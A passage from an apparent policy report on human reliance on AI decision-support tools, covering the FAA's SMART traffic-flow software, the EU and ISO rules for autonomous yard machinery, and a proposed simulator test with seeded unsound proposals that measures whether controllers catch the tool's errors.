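In the United States, the most relevant document is *Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Smith, Roth and colleagues, 2025). It covers tools that generate alerts, help diagnose faults or recommend plans, and is written for the people who design and buy them. It came from an FAA-funded research project and doesn't bind developers by itself. But the FAA buys and runs its own air traffic systems, so its managers could write a reliance test into a contract without a new regulation.

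The FAA's separate roadmap for AI safety focuses on responsibility. According to Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, designers must set out which responsibilities belong to people and which requirements belong to systems. A clear division helps, but it doesn't show that a controller responsible for catching errors is able to do so.

On 21 September 2026 the FAA launched Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) around three Washington-area airports, including Reagan National. Air Space Intelligence is building it under a 12-year, $875 million contract awarded in June, according to Reuters' *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* (2026). SMART combines 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict congestion and suggest changes to schedules and routes. It advises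 the staff who plan traffic flows, while controllers still keep aircraft apart. Its purpose is to reduce delays. According to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*, it isn't meant to improve safety.

MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports* reports the FAA's assurances about who is in charge: SMART can't replace controllers or take over an aircraft, staff review all its recommendations, and local leaders can accept or decline them. Phillip Buckendorf, chief executive of the software's maker, also explained it amid public anxiety about AI in an interview with Rose (2026), *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*.

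A promise of human review means little unless it is clear how long each review takes and what it catches. If a traffic manager received 90 suggestions in a six-hour shift, reviewing each for four minutes would take the whole shift.

OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) reports doubts that software made for airline dispatchers can scale up to the national airspace. In WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026), retired controller Dave Riley calls the software "another tool in the toolbox" and doubts that it will do much about the staffing shortage. The controllers' union says it had no part in designing, testing or implementing the software, so it can't judge the effect on controllers.

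The union's absence matters most for reliance. SMART is intended only to reduce delays, but if it overestimates how much traffic a sector can take and a traffic manager accepts its plan, the controller in that sector has to handle the extra aircraft without having seen the suggestion. The manager's overtrust could therefore overload a controller in another office.

No evaluation of SMART's forecasts, or of how staff rely on them, appears to be public yet. The Air Current's *FAA awards key $875 million air traffic management contract* quotes an FAA official as saying that operational validation would begin in the autumn, with full implementation due by the end of 2028. FedScoop reports that the agency is still testing the platform and training staff. Fewer delays next summer wouldn't show that SMART had helped, because the weather and airline schedules will also differ. The FAA could learn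 more by withholding a random share of suggestions and comparing the results, much as Alibaba randomly assigned packing instructions. To assess reliance, it would also have to record which suggestions staff rejected and check a sample of those they accepted.

### Rules for yards

Yard rules are mostly meant to make the machine safe without depending on anyone's judgement of it. The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires autonomous mobile machines to work in a protected enclosure, detect people and obstacles, or do both. Where relevant, a supervisor must be able to see what the machine is doing, receive alerts about dangerous situations, and stop it or move it to a safe position remotely.

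Where relevant, the regulation also requires machines whose behaviour changes through learning to communicate what they are going to do and why, in a way operators can understand. This could help an operator spot a bad action, but the regulation doesn't require anyone to test whether it does.

ISO 3691-4, the international standard for driverless industrial trucks, sets requirements for operating zones and for the systems that detect people. Those detection systems must generally reach a reliability level of less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The standard sets no comparable limit on how often a supervisor may miss a fault. In the United States, workplace safety rules for marine terminals require employers to set vehicle routes and traffic rules but don't require them to measure reliance on automation either.

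This approach makes sense for mechanics and lorry drivers, who may have no display to check. It is less adequate for a remote operator deciding whether to let a crane finish a lift. Existing machinery law already requires manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, so they could address that decision under it. It is easy to foresee that an operator might stop watching a crane after thousands of lifts without a problem, or that a lorry driver might cut in front of tractors that always give way.

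### Turning a requirement into a test

If a contract for a conflict resolution tool requires that "the user can judge when to rely on the output", a developer could claim to meet this requirement by citing favourable questionnaire results. To make the requirement testable, the buyer must first define what counts as an unsound proposal, such as one that would bring two aircraft closer than the required separation.

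The buyer then needs a limit on how often controllers accept unsound proposals. In this invented example, one proposal in 1,000 is unsound, and the buyer can tolerate controllers carrying out one unsound proposal for every 10,000 the tool makes. Controllers may therefore accept no more than 10 percent of the unsound proposals.

Engineers choose seeded errors that resemble the tool's real failures, such as using an outdated clearance, overestimating a climb rate or ignoring a third aircraft. They should include errors that controllers cannot notice from the display. Omitting those would make controllers seem better at catching errors and hide a fault in the tool.

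Each controller works through several simulator sessions in which every proposal is sound except one near the end. The controller fails if they issue the unsound instruction and don't correct it within 30 seconds. The tool passes if the results show, with 95 percent confidence, that controllers accept fewer than 10 percent of unsound proposals.

| Controllers tested | Most failures allowed | Chance of passing if controllers really accept 2% of unsound proposals |
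|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 56% |
| 46 | 1 | 77% |
| 61 | 2 | 88% |

At each test size, a tool whose users really accept 10 percent of unsound proposals has less than a 5 percent chance of passing. The main drawback of the smaller tests is that they are more likely to fail good tools. MAHALO, the European simulator project, tested 34 controllers, which would be too few for a tool to pass with even one failure.

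Controllers could pass this part of the test by rejecting every proposal, so it needs a second criterion. A rejection should count as an error only if replaying the traffic shows that the controller's own plan was clearly worse, perhaps by adding more than two miles to a route. The contract could limit these errors to 10 percent of sound proposals.

The buyer should also compare controllers with and without the tool on conflicts it fails to flag, as Metzger and Parasuraman did.

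An overall pass could hide a weakness on one kind of error. If 61 controllers are split among three kinds of seeded error, only about 20 face each kind. Both permitted failures could involve the same kind, and 2 failures in 20 are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 28 percent. Applying the 10 percent limit to each kind separately would take 183 controllers, each given one error. A buyer who can't recruit that many could use all 61 to test the most dangerous kind.

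Controllers are probably less alert in everyday work than in a simulator test. A regulator could therefore approve the tool on condition that the provider keeps reviewing a random sample of accepted proposals, using records like those described in EXP-09.

Yards could use the same method for crane operators, with a simulated lift in which a trailer is still locked to the container. The limit on missed faults would depend on the risk of injury and damage, and the limit on needless stops on the cost of delaying the ship. For planning software, the yard would first have to decide whose goals define a good move.
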